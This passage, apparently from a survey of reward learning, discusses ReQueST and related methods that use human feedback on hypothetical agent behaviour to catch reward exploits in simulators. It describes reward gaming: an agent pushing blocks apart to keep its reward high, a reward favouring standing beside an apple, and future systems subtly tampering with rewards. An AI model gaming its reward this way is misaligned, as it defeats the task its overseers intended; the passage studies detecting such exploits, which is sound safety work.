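*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with human data. An agent had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the environment model. Labeling took only ten hours. One contractor drew reward curves for 500 clips of random actions, and later for 200 clips that the first reward model scored especially high or low.

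The resulting agent collected two apples on average. A standard agent trained on the true reward collected all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning, even in the easiest arena. Across arenas of different sizes, ReQueST reduced falls by a factor of 3 to 20, and every fall during its training was a contractor's mistake. The agent was about as safe when the researchers removed all the falls from the exploration data, so the environment model didn't need examples of falls, and clips near the edge were apparently enough.

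In another version, the distance between two blocks determined the agent's reward. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart to keep its reward permanently high and barely attempted the task. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task. Its reward came from a model trained on the contractor's curves, which were negative near the blocks, so the agent gained nothing by moving them.

The contractors drew their curves by distance to the nearest apple, so the policy with the highest reward would have been to walk up to an apple and stand there. The researchers noticed this fault themselves rather than through labels, and added a hand-written bonus for eating an apple.

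Searching for useful behavior can also be slow. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) found that ReQueST took more than three minutes to produce one 50-step clip in the car-racing game. For the best reward model, the person giving feedback would have waited four hours in total. The researchers instead had a person drive inside the learned environment model for five minutes, deliberately making mistakes, and used clips from that drive. These clips were more varied, and the resulting agent scored somewhat higher, though the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.06).

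A person can quickly produce crashes and wrong turns, but will probably not think of an exploit that depends on a quirk of the reward model. The search for high predicted reward is meant to find those exploits. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest starting with a person's driving and then running a few rounds of search.

### Finding an exploit before it does harm

Labeling what an agent does can reveal an exploit without harming anyone if the agent trains in a simulator, as it did in all four PBRR tasks. It also focuses the judge on errors that training actually reaches. With real patients, the same procedure would begin by training an agent that cuts costs at the expense of their health, and the first judgments would come too late to prevent the harm. Labeling hypothetical behavior is clearly better there, if someone can build a good enough environment model from safe data.

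The environment model limits which exploits a search can find. For a search to catch the near misses that ruined the new agents in Hero, the model would have to draw a shot passing just beside a spider accurately enough for a judge to see that it missed. The model also has to cover the conditions the agent will meet. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that their agent coped when either the road or the grass changed color, but drove much worse when both did. They think the reward model had learned to associate gray with road and green with grass. A search confined to gray roads and green grass would not reveal that mistake.

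Developers can widen the search by varying the environment as well as the behavior. Comparisons made only on flat ground, for example, give no evidence about whether people would rather a robot climbed a hill or went around it. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) propose a method that samples several rewards consistent with the judgments so far, works out how a robot would behave if each were the true one, and asks a person to rank the results. *CRED* (2026) takes the same approach and describes how an optimizer also chooses features such as terrain and obstacles to make each comparison as informative as possible.

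ReQueST is also limited by the length of its clips, which lasted 50 steps in the car-racing game, while an insulin episode lasts 5,760. A search over short clips could easily miss harm that builds up over days, and a judge might not recognize it in a clip that short. Training an agent for longer in a simulator and labeling the result would be a more direct way to find the error in the repaired insulin reward. Neither approach helps if the judge can't recognize the exploit. Rahtz and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that judges can recognize exploits in current tasks, but say this assumption may be too strong for future systems that tamper with their rewards in subtle ways.

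For an agent that starts from scratch, the two methods' labels cover different behavior. PBRR's comparisons cover the reference policy and the agent at the end of each round, but not the stages in between. The hand-written reward still scores those stages, which may be why so few rounds were enough. Rahtz's first 500 clips came from random actions, so their labels roughly covered the behavior of an agent early in training.

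But Rahtz's agent did not learn a policy from the reward model. At each decision it simulated 128 random action sequences, chose the one with the highest predicted reward, carried out the first half and planned again. This is close to best-of-n with n = 128, which is much weaker optimization than the millions of training steps that exposed flaws in the frozen reward models in Atari. Kazantzidis and colleagues also used a planner that chooses among sampled sequences. A relearning test on reward models trained from hypothetical behavior would show whether they remain reliable when an agent trains on them for millions of steps.
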